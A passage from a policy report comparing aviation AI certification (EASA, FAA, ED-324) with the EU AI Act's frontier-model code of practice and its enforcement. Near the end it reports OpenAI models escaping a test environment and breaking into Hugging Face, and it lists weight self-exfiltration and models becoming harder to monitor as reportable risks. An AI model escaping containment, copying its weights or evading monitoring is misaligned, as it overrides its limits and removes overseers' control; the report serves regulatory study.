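This lets regulators keep up with new techniques, and early applicants give them real cases to learn from. The drawback is that much of the content takes shape before formal rulemaking begins. EASA has consulted the public on its concept papers, but it also developed them through joint research projects with industry. Companies that took part had an early chance to influence what counted as good evidence, and later competitors may find those choices already built into DS.AI.

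The FAA, by contrast, works out evidence for individual projects first and expects broader standards to follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network that recommends cruise altitudes is safe. Collins deliberately chose a low-risk function, at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA's approach produced an agreed means of compliance without a new framework, but it gives other firms less advance notice of what the agency will accept. EASA also uses special conditions, so the two agencies differ less in practice than in strategy.

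### Pilots object, and the comments await answers

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public would have three months to comment. EASA lists the closing date as 10 March 2026, so it evidently allowed a fourth month.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations, made some of the clearest public objections. It told Halldale that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could appear to give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This position conflicts with level 2, in which a system may make decisions automatically under human oversight.

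An autopilot already changes the controls without asking the pilot to approve each movement, so automatic action can't be unacceptable in itself. The association has a stronger case where pilots can't tell why a system has acted or when it has reached its limits. It fears that, outside its operating domain, an AI system could stop giving answers or invent them without warning the user. EASA's requirements for defined domains, monitoring and explainability address that fear, but their value depends on whether the warnings work in conditions the developer did not foresee.

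The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or trace how they reach decisions. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out most deep neural networks, whereas EASA would accept incomplete understanding if other safeguards compensate for it. Both sides want reliable evidence, but they disagree about whether extensive testing and independent protection can replace an understanding of the model's logic. EASA's position is reasonable for an advisory system with an effective backup. When a system's errors could destroy the aircraft, the pilots' position is close to EASA's own current limits.

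The association also objects to manufacturers using pilots' operational data without collective consent, and wants pilots to be compensated if the data have commercial value. It also opposes using the data to punish pilots. These demands are partly about labour relations, but they also concern safety, because pilots who fear punishment may report fewer problems and leave developers with worse data.

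AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had still not responded to comments on the proposal, six months after the consultation closed. The second proposal, planned for 2026, had not been published either. Until EASA publishes it, manufacturers know the general form of the requirements but not exactly how EASA will write them into the rules for each field.

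### EASA's advice to other regulators

EASA presented its approach to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities at a conference in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026. It called proportionality a "cornerstone", meaning that the effort to prove a system safe should match both the risk and how far people rely on the system. An AI tool may not need formal qualification if an engineer independently checks everything it produces, but it should be qualified if a firm uses its output in safety-related work without such a check.

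This is a sensible way to avoid spending years assessing a harmless tool, but it depends on engineers actually checking the outputs. An engineer who has approved a thousand correct outputs may examine the next one less carefully. The firm would still call this independent verification, and a regulator would have to look at the engineer's work to notice that the checks had become less careful.

EASA told the conference that it saw more value in shared terminology, common questions and similar expectations about evidence than in other countries copying one model unchanged. It said authorities could adapt these to their own circumstances. As modest first steps, it suggested that an authority find out where firms already use AI, bring together staff from different specialities, and hold early, non-binding technical discussions with applicants.

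The paper also advises authorities to consider what expertise, documents and access to test evidence they themselves need. Many will find this harder than adopting EASA's terms, because they can easily reuse a definition of learning assurance but need people who can tell whether a manufacturer's data and tests support its claims.

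## The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft

EASA's proposed rules leave much of the engineering detail to ED-324/ARP6983, a consensus standard that EUROCAE is writing with SAE International, an American engineering standards body. Their joint committee wants aviation authorities to recognise it as a means of compliance, as they already recognise DO-178C for conventional software. The standard was still a draft in early December 2026.

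### Where the trace breaks

Developers who follow DO-178C can trace any piece of code to the requirement behind it. The committee first examined whether this works for machine learning, and published its findings in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). Warwick reports in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the committee found existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

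Suppose a neural network has to recommend a cruising altitude. Training gives it thousands of numerical weights, one of which might be −0.37. No requirement specifies that value, and an engineer who reads it learns nothing about altitude. Programmers can still trace the code that multiplies and adds the weights back to a description of the trained network, but they can't trace that description back to what the system is for. The FAA identifies the same gap in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, and expects conventional methods to work, with some adaptation, for the hardware and software that run the network.

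ED-324 fills the gap with learning assurance and leaves the rest of the work to the older standards.

### From the data to the aircraft

Developers must assure the "machine learning constituent" as a unit. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the committee presented to an FAA meeting, defines this as one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. For the altitude network, it would include the code that prepares temperature and wind readings. That code may be only a few ordinary lines, but if it supplies Fahrenheit where the network expects Celsius, even a well-trained network will give bad advice.

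Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. ED-324 adds another V for the model, so the whole process looks like a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its stages, which run roughly as follows:

1. System engineers assess the hazards as they would for any equipment, set the assurance level, and define what the constituent must do.
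2. The developers prepare the data, train the model and test it, much as in EASA's version of learning assurance. They also check that the constituent's requirements are correct and complete.
3. Programmers and hardware engineers implement the model under DO-178C and DO-254, its counterpart for electronic hardware.
4. The developers check that the assembled constituent still performs like the model they trained.

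The last check is necessary because every part can pass its own tests while the whole system gives different answers from the network that was trained. For example, engineers might train the altitude network on a computer that uses high-precision numbers, then run it on a small chip that stores its output in 8 bits. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so over a range of 40,000 feet the output moves in steps of about 157 feet. If the best altitude is almost midway between two permitted cruising levels, rounding alone could change the recommendation.

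As in DO-178C, the amount of work depends on the possible harm. The hazard assessment determines which objectives apply and what evidence the developer must produce. The committee was still changing the number of objectives in August 2025.

### Why the first issue covers so little

The first issue of the standard, as drafted, covers only models that developers train offline on labelled examples and freeze before use. It also goes no higher than assurance level C, which on an airliner normally corresponds to "major" failures, and it sets equivalent limits for air traffic systems. If the hazard assessment results in a higher level, the developer can't use the standard.

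SAE International and EUROCAE present these limits as a guard against "novelty uncertainties". Engineers have little service experience to show how well learning assurance predicts a model's behaviour in flight. If the method has a flaw, the level C limit restricts the damage. Freezing the model keeps the developers' test results valid. Labelled examples let them count errors because each comes with a correct answer, whereas in reinforcement learning there may be no correct action to compare with.

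The level C limit is less protective for small aircraft. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a function whose failure would be catastrophic requires level A in a large passenger aircraft, but may require only level C in many light aeroplanes. A developer could therefore apply the standard to a function whose failure could destroy a light aircraft, unless the regulator adds a limit based on harm. EASA's proposal reportedly includes such a limit by excluding systems that could fail catastrophically.

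On airliners, the limit excludes most functions that would let AI control the aircraft in place of a pilot. It could also exclude the runway camera described earlier, if a wrong outline just before landing counted as hazardous. The manufacturer would then have to redesign the system so that the error had less serious consequences, or negotiate its own method. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which works by consensus, had not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B.

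The standard also covers fewer techniques than EASA's proposal, which includes unsupervised learning. A manufacturer that uses unsupervised learning could have objectives to meet but no industry method for meeting them.

The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security. Leaving out human factors matters after the 737 MAX, because an advisory system can perform exactly as its developers measured and still mislead a busy crew. EASA's proposal has its own human factors requirements, so European applicants would still have to address them. EUROCAE is preparing separate reports on both topics.

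The committee seems to have scaled back its plans. StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists the document under an earlier number, AS6983, as a "process standard" for products "implementing AI". The current title refers only to machine learning, and SAE has changed the prefix from AS (aerospace standard) to ARP (recommended practice).

### Seven and a half years

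On its page EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the organisation gives 31 December 2026 as the target for publishing ED-324. It has already missed two earlier targets:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | EUROCAE and SAE set up the joint committee |
| April 2021 | SAE publishes the committee's analysis of existing standards |
| December 2024 | The committee publishes a taxonomy of terms |
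| April 2025 | SAE's first ballot on the draft ends, with about 1,800 comments |
| August to September 2025 | EUROCAE holds an open consultation |
| June 2026 | First of the missed publication targets |
| July to September 2026 | Second missed target |
| 31 December 2026 | Current target |
| June 2027 | Target for a report on what reinforcement learning would require |

The committee was supposed to release its first report within six months, but SAE published it 22 months after the committee began. The ballot caused some of the later delay. Spending only ten minutes on each of the 1,800 comments would take members 300 hours, and many probably led to much longer arguments.

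No parliament had to approve this work, yet in the same period the EU proposed, adopted and amended the entire AI Act. The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because it is easier to require "sufficiently representative" data than to agree on how an engineer proves it. Still, the comparison shows that taking the method out of legislation does not by itself make the method quick to write. ASTM's committee produces new editions for small aeroplanes quickly because its members are revising methods they already understand, whereas the aviation AI committee first had to decide what counted as evidence.

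Supervised learning was already well established in 2019, so changes in the technique can't be the main reason for the delay. Newer techniques will have to wait longer. Reinforcement learning is left to a second issue of the standard, and even the report on what the standard would need for it isn't due until June 2027. EASA's concept paper has covered reinforcement learning since June 2026.

Other aviation standards vary in how quickly they are written and revised. In early 2024, a EUROCAE group formed in 2019 published guidance on endurance testing for electric propulsion. DO-254 dates from 2000, and EUROCAE does not expect to publish a revision until 2028.

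### Regulators have not yet recognised it

No regulator has formally recognised ED-324 because its text is not final. EUROCAE notes that EASA referred to the draft in its proposed rules, but those rules were also still unfinished in September 2026.

EASA acknowledged the electric propulsion guidance as a proposed means of compliance about ten months after the guidance was published. At roughly the same pace, it would do the same for ED-324 in late 2027. It could take longer, because EASA must also finish the rules that the standard is meant to support.

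Bezzecchi and colleagues report different reservations on each side of the Atlantic. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking. It also set conditions for recognizing the standard: it must serve both aircraft and air traffic systems, cover the whole development of a constituent, and reflect practical experience from several uses. The last condition may be hard to meet, since EUROCAE now expects to publish the accompanying report on use cases in June 2027, about six months after the standard.

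The FAA has a more basic objection, which is that the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input. For the altitude network, a sensitivity test might check that a one-knot change in the wind does not move the recommendation by several thousand feet.

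This resembles the old complaint that DO-178C measures careful work more than safety. It has more force here because developers can't check the model's logic by reading it. The committee's draft partly answers it by also requiring developers to verify the trained model's performance. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how much to rely on evidence about process and how much on evidence about performance. Both are needed, because a test score means little if the test images were chosen badly, and a careful process can still produce a poor model.

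Some engineers have begun designing for ED-324 while it is still a draft that no one has to follow. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes work on a compiler for a machine learning chip. The project follows DO-178C and DO-254 closely, partly because ED-324 is expected to reuse them.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA started later than EASA. Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, dates the FAA's work to an advisory committee's 2022 recommendation and says the agency began writing the roadmap in May 2023. It appeared more than four years after EASA's first AI roadmap, as The Air Current pointed out.

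The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service. Those regulations already require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. In the FAA's view, there is no accepted way to prove this for a trained model. The FAA gives lower priority to "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation and may need new regulations, for example to require recurrent certification.

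The roadmap also tells readers to treat AI as a computer or algorithm and never as a person. One reason is liability. If people describe a system as a copilot, they may start to think it can be responsible for a mistake, whereas the FAA holds the system's designer responsible.

The FAA prefers to begin new projects where failures would do little harm, such as in advisory functions, experimental aircraft and small drones. It works out what evidence is needed with each applicant in an "issue paper", which records how they will resolve an unusual certification question. Collins Aerospace went through this process for the altitude network mentioned earlier, which replaced an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins first submitted a white paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that applies to several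 of its equipment standards, so Collins does not have to negotiate the same method for each.

This gave the FAA a real case years before the industry standard was ready, but a very easy one. The network imitates a calculation that engineers already understand, so they can compare its answers with the original algorithm's, which they couldn't do for a network that recognises runways in camera images.

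The agency planned to turn experience of this kind into general guidance:

- Draft policy documents were due in the last quarter of 2024. They would ask applicants to disclose planned uses of AI early and list issues to discuss.
- Papers setting out stable policy for particular uses were due in early 2026.
- Advisory circulars and the SAE/EUROCAE standard had no date.

The FAA also proposed a separate industry standard for validating some models as "black boxes", but left open who would write it.

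Progress towards a circular appears slow. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. Research has also been slow to reach the public. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, is dated June 2026 but covers work that ended in September 2024. In 2024 the FAA thought that internationally harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. That looks optimistic, because the industry committee has not finished its guidance for level C.

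### Who writes the method

The committee's two EUROCAE chairs come from Airbus and Thales, which are likely to use the standard. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) shows that the co-chairs came from the same two companies in 2021. The current secretary works for an aerospace supplier and the document editor for AVSI, an industry research cooperative. Regulators and universities also contribute, but hold none of these posts. Regulators can hold such posts, since an EASA official co-chairs EUROCAE's group on air traffic equipment standards.

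EUROCAE's members also control publication. Each year they elect its council from candidates nominated by full members, and the council approves new working groups and finished documents. Non-members could comment on the draft. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited them to register for access, but the consultation lasted only about six weeks.

The draft's content gives little support to a simple story of regulatory capture. Manufacturers could profit from AI in more critical systems, yet their committee left those systems out. But the limits may burden small companies more than large ones. Airbus has the resources to negotiate a special method for a level B system, while a start-up may have to wait for the second issue.

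A subtler problem is that EASA may overlook the same weaknesses as the committee, because the standard and EASA's guidance developed together. Both use the concepts of the machine learning constituent, the W-shaped process and learning assurance, and EASA takes part in the committee. This overlap makes it easier for a manufacturer to satisfy both. It also makes the FAA's criticism valuable, even if that criticism delays agreement. When the final text appears, both agencies can accept it with corrections, as the FAA did with 16 of ASTM's 50 standards for small aeroplanes.

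## The EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models

The EU also separates duties from methods for frontier AI. Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act set binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes how developers can meet them. The code's drafters finished it far faster than the aviation committee has managed with ED-324. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has had the power to enforce the duties.

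### Four duties but no safety target

All developers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". In the Act, this term means a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, could have a significant impact across the EU and can spread at scale.

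The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Engineers often estimate training at six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would be just over the line:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

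The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so the rules can cover a dangerous model trained with less compute. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of these articles, lists the criteria, which include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission can change the threshold itself by delegated act. These powers make the threshold less rigid than its place in a statute suggests, though aviation regulators keep their own exact figure, one in a billion, in guidance.

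The EU AI Act's *Article 55* sets four duties for developers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
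- They must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattacks.

These duties leave most of the method open, but they are weaker objectives than those for large aircraft. Section 25.1309 requires a result, namely that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable. Article 55 mostly requires activities and sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. Under the code, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

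### What relying on the code gives a developer

A developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. None yet exists for the duties in Article 55. A developer that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

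| Method | Who writes it | What a firm gains by following it | Who judges a different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC in European aviation | EASA | Presumption of compliance | The competent authority, before the firm uses the method |
| Harmonised standard for Article 55 | European standards bodies | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | The Commission |
| Code of practice | Independent experts chosen by the AI Office | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption | The Commission |

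The safety part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a developer kept every commitment and still broke the law. An airline that follows an acceptable means of compliance (AMC) has firmer protection against such a finding.

Still, signing has practical advantages. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other routes would. The Commission has also said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information. Much the same pressure keeps most airlines on the published method.

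Unlike European aviation law, Article 55 does not require advance approval of an alternative method, so a developer can release a model before the Commission has assessed its method. But the Commission judges alternatives for the whole EU, whereas one national aviation authority need not accept what another has approved. The code probably influences the Commission's judgements. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the code informs how the Commission assesses developers that have not signed it. A company that refuses to sign may therefore still have to explain why its own method is as good as the code's.

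The code could also become legally stricter without any change to its text. Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may give a code "general validity" by implementing act, a procedure that involves a committee of member states. The effect of this is unclear, but on one reading the code would become the only accepted way to comply, even for companies that hadn't signed it. As of September 2026, the Commission still described the code as voluntary.

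The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, were originally responsible for assessing whether the code is adequate, and both approved it on 1 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus has since given the assessment to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. National governments therefore now advise on the assessment instead of jointly making it.

### From risk assessment to the model report

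The safety chapter has ten commitments in 40 pages. Each commitment contains measures, which range from broad aims to exact deadlines. Under the commitments on risk, a developer works through six steps before it releases a model:

| Step | What the code fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Four risks are always on the list | Any further risks, and the scenarios for each |
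| Test the model | Tests must be at least state of the art, and outsiders must usually take part | Which tests to run and how to score them |
| Estimate the risk | The estimate must cover probability and severity | Figures, a matrix or words such as "moderate" |
| Decide whether it is acceptable | Measurable risk tiers and a safety margin | Where the tiers begin, how wide the margin is and what counts as acceptable |
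| Reduce the risk | Safeguards must withstand attempts to remove or evade them | Which safeguards to use |
| Report | The contents and the deadline | The argument that the risk is acceptable |

The four compulsory risks are attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For the first, a developer might write a scenario in which a biology graduate asks the model for help growing a dangerous virus. The developer could then run an "uplift study", which compares how well people do on a related but harmless task with and without the model.

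The code requires the testers to draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the attackers in the scenario could, for instance by removing its tendency to refuse requests. They also need enough time, and the code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

Suppose the developer has decided that the model reaches a dangerous tier if it doubles a novice's chance of success. In the study, 10 of 50 people succeed with the model and 6 of 50 without it. The ratio is about 1.7, so the model appears to be below the tier. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 4.2, and the true ratio could easily be above 2. The code requires an "appropriate" safety margin to account for this kind of uncertainty, but doesn't specify its size.

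The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it. The code lists possible safeguards, such as filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask and limiting access to vetted customers, but does not require any particular one.

The developer puts all of this into a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must contain a detailed justification for releasing the model, the conditions under which that justification would fail, the results of the relevant tests, and any available reports from outside evaluators. For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can see for themselves what a score means.

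The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The developer itself decides whether to release the model and does not need the Office's approval, whereas an aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate before its customers can fly. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months.

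The code departs most from aviation in letting developers set the tiers. Boeing rated the severity of an MCAS malfunction itself, but it used the FAA's published scale. Under the code, a developer draws up the scale and rates its own model on it. Two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions while both following the code.

There is a reasonable case for not setting a common threshold. British officials could derive a limit for aircraft from accident rates, but nobody has a similar record of disasters caused by frontier AI. A common threshold set in 2025 might have been badly wrong, and companies would have built their tests around it. Without one, however, officials cannot easily compare the results. GovAI finds that developers assess biological risks with different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and wants more comparable assessments. These would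 also give the AI Office the data it needs to set a common scale later.

### Where the code is more exact

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In the code, Samwald and colleagues turn this into deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
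- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

A suspicion with reasonable likelihood is enough to start the process, so a company cannot wait until it has proved the cause.

The security measures come closest to aviation's division between objective and method. An appendix lists at least one measure for each aim, such as encryption of at least 256 bits to prevent unauthorised access to stored models. A developer that departs from a listed measure must use another that achieves the same aim, and justify it in the model report. This resembles an AltMoC, except that the developer doesn't need prior approval.

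The code requires companies to assign clear responsibilities for managing risk. It also contains a small presumption of its own, since it describes one arrangement that counts as sufficient. Under that arrangement, among other things, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Separating the jobs should reduce the kind of pressure that Boeing's authorised representatives reported, though the monitoring executive still works for the developer.

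Outside evaluators are a further check. They must be financially independent of the developer, and the developer must give them adequate access and time. A developer can go without them if it searches early and still cannot find qualified people, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

It can also skip them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Such a model must not score higher than the earlier model on relevant tests, apart from minor differences, and must not create a materially different risk scenario. This resembles the changed product rule that let Boeing keep old requirements for parts of the 737 MAX. The code's version is better designed in one respect, because developers must compare the risks of the whole model, including any new way it could cause harm, and not only the parts that have changed.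 However, the earlier model need not have gone through the full assessment if it was on the market before the code appeared.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed detailed rules in the AI Act for the most capable AI models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Legislators added codes of practice to the Act during the final negotiations, held behind closed doors.

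The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and received 427 submissions to its opening consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting, on 30 September. The Office appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to lead the working groups and write the text. The nine who wrote the safety chapter included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Most of the 13 worked at institutions outside the EU.

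| Date | Version | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages | Written comments and meetings |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages | Comments due by 15 January 2025 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with the safety section as a separate document | A last round of comments, workshops and meetings |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code, in three chapters | Signatures and the official assessments |

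The fast drafting schedule caused problems. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts acknowledged that they had mainly refined the commitments and had not made sure all the parts fitted together. Participants had less than four weeks, over Christmas, to respond. The final code still missed its legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months.

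Civil society groups complained that model developers had privileged access. The developers had their own workshops with the experts, while other participants met the experts mainly in large online sessions where few could speak. Defenders of the process point to Article 56, under which the AI Office may invite developers to "participate" while others "may support the process". They add that developers are the only firms the code addresses and know the technology best. The experts were also free to meet anyone else who asked.

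The law allowed the special access, but the access may still have affected the result. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited a final round of feedback, including in provider workshops, and the Commission published no further draft before the final version four months later. The experts must keep details of the drafting confidential until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees otherwise. Outsiders therefore can't easily trace a late change to the company that asked for it.

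The text itself gives mixed evidence. Developers kept control of the risk tiers, as they would have wanted, but they also accepted outside evaluators and almost unredacted reports to a regulator, which many companies would rather avoid. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what leading AI companies had already promised or were doing, and found precedents for most of the draft's safety measures. A method built largely on existing practice is easier to adopt, but it can also leave out whatever the companies had overlooked.

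The experts finished in just over nine months, compared with more than seven years so far for ED-324. They did not need consensus, so they could keep a rule that many participants disliked. Developers also had a reason to cooperate, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. But the aviation committee also has a different task, which is to settle what evidence shows that a trained model is safe enough to fly. The code often requires the "state of the art" and leaves each developer to work out what that is.

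### Who signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An April version of the list had 28. Eight companies, none of them a major model developer, were no longer listed in September, and one had been added. Many of the remaining signatories have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter matters in practice to only a few of them.

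xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter. It must show in other ways that it complies with the duties on transparency and copyright. The AI Act expressly allows developers of less risky models to skip the safety commitments, but has no such provision for a company that wants only those. The Commission accepted the partial signature anyway.

Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest openly available models, are not listed as signatories either. Article 55 binds all four companies if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market. Their cases will test the "alternative adequate means" route, because the Commission will have to decide how far another method can differ from the code and still be adequate.

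### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, which gave them time to prepare. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* notes. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also demand documents and order a company to take corrective measures.

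The AI Office has few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Office's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The FAA had 45 people overseeing Boeing's delegated unit alone, and that was probably too few.

The first difficult case arose in July 2026, before the powers took effect, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

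OpenAI had signed the code, which commits companies to reporting serious incidents across "the entire model lifecycle" and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks. But Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which put the breach in a "murky area" for enforcement. A code can include commitments that go beyond the law, but a regulator may not be able to punish a company for breaking them. If dangerous incidents increasingly happen during testing, legislators would have to change the Act to close that gap.

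On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions on Article 55. The Office now expects companies to have either signed the code or met the requirements of its three chapters another way. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could give it information that companies leave out of their reports.

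In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier took a harder line. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers must "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Signatories' model reports should already cover part of this, since the code gives less readable model reasoning as an example of a change to report.

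The steps the Commission has made public so far are mostly requests of this kind. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is not at the level he would like. In an open letter, The Future Society and two other civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers and to make sure officials can verify developers' claims, for example about test results. The second request addresses the code's main weakness, which is that the regulator depends heavily on the honesty of developers who set their own tiers and report their own scores. Outside evaluators reduce this dependence, but the developer selects them.

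### How the code can change

The AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of the code "as appropriate", particularly as standards emerge. Officials expect a review at least every two years, so the first would be due by mid-2027. As of September 2026, the text on the Commission's page was still the July 2025 version.

Revising the code could be harder than revising an AMC. The AI Office would probably have to organise another round of drafting, the Commission would have to assess the result, and companies would have to decide whether to sign the new version.

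Parts of the code can stay current without being revised. A developer that must use "at least state-of-the-art" tests has to replace them when better ones appear. This avoids the problem of the FAA's outdated guidance on pilot response. The disadvantage is that a company may not learn that its tests are out of date until a regulator asks about them.

The Commission is also issuing guidance to supplement the code. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the commitments consistently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the commitment on risk responsibilities and provides a detailed checklist that draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. The checklist is voluntary, but the code requires signatories to interpret their commitments in line with AI Office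 guidance, so companies may see following documents like this one as the safest way to comply.

Exact figures are harder to update through interpretation. For example, companies must protect their models against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. AI tools are making skilled hacking cheaper, so the same budget will buy a more dangerous attack each year. Guidance can encourage companies to prepare for stronger attackers, but the code's minimum will stay the same until someone rewrites it.

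## European technical standards for high-risk AI

The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but by then the standards bodies had published only one of the main standards meant to show companies how to comply. The EU postponed the duties, and the postponement took effect six days before the deadline.

High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. They are a different category from the frontier models that the code of practice covers, although a company can build a high-risk system on a frontier model. The Act sets the requirements for high-risk systems and relies on harmonised standards for the methods of meeting them. The EU has divided much of its product law this way since 1985.

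### From a request to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, write the standards. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21. Its standard on quality management, EN 18286, is the first to have completed the whole procedure:

1. **Request.** The Commission asked for a set of AI standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. The European Commission replaced that request in 2025 with one that matched the final law.
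2. **Drafting.** Experts in a working group write the text by consensus. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they don't draft or vote.
3. **Enquiry.** National bodies collect comments and vote. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates this stage from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and notes that 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade union and consumer groups, could also comment.
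4. **Formal vote.** National bodies normally vote again on the final text.
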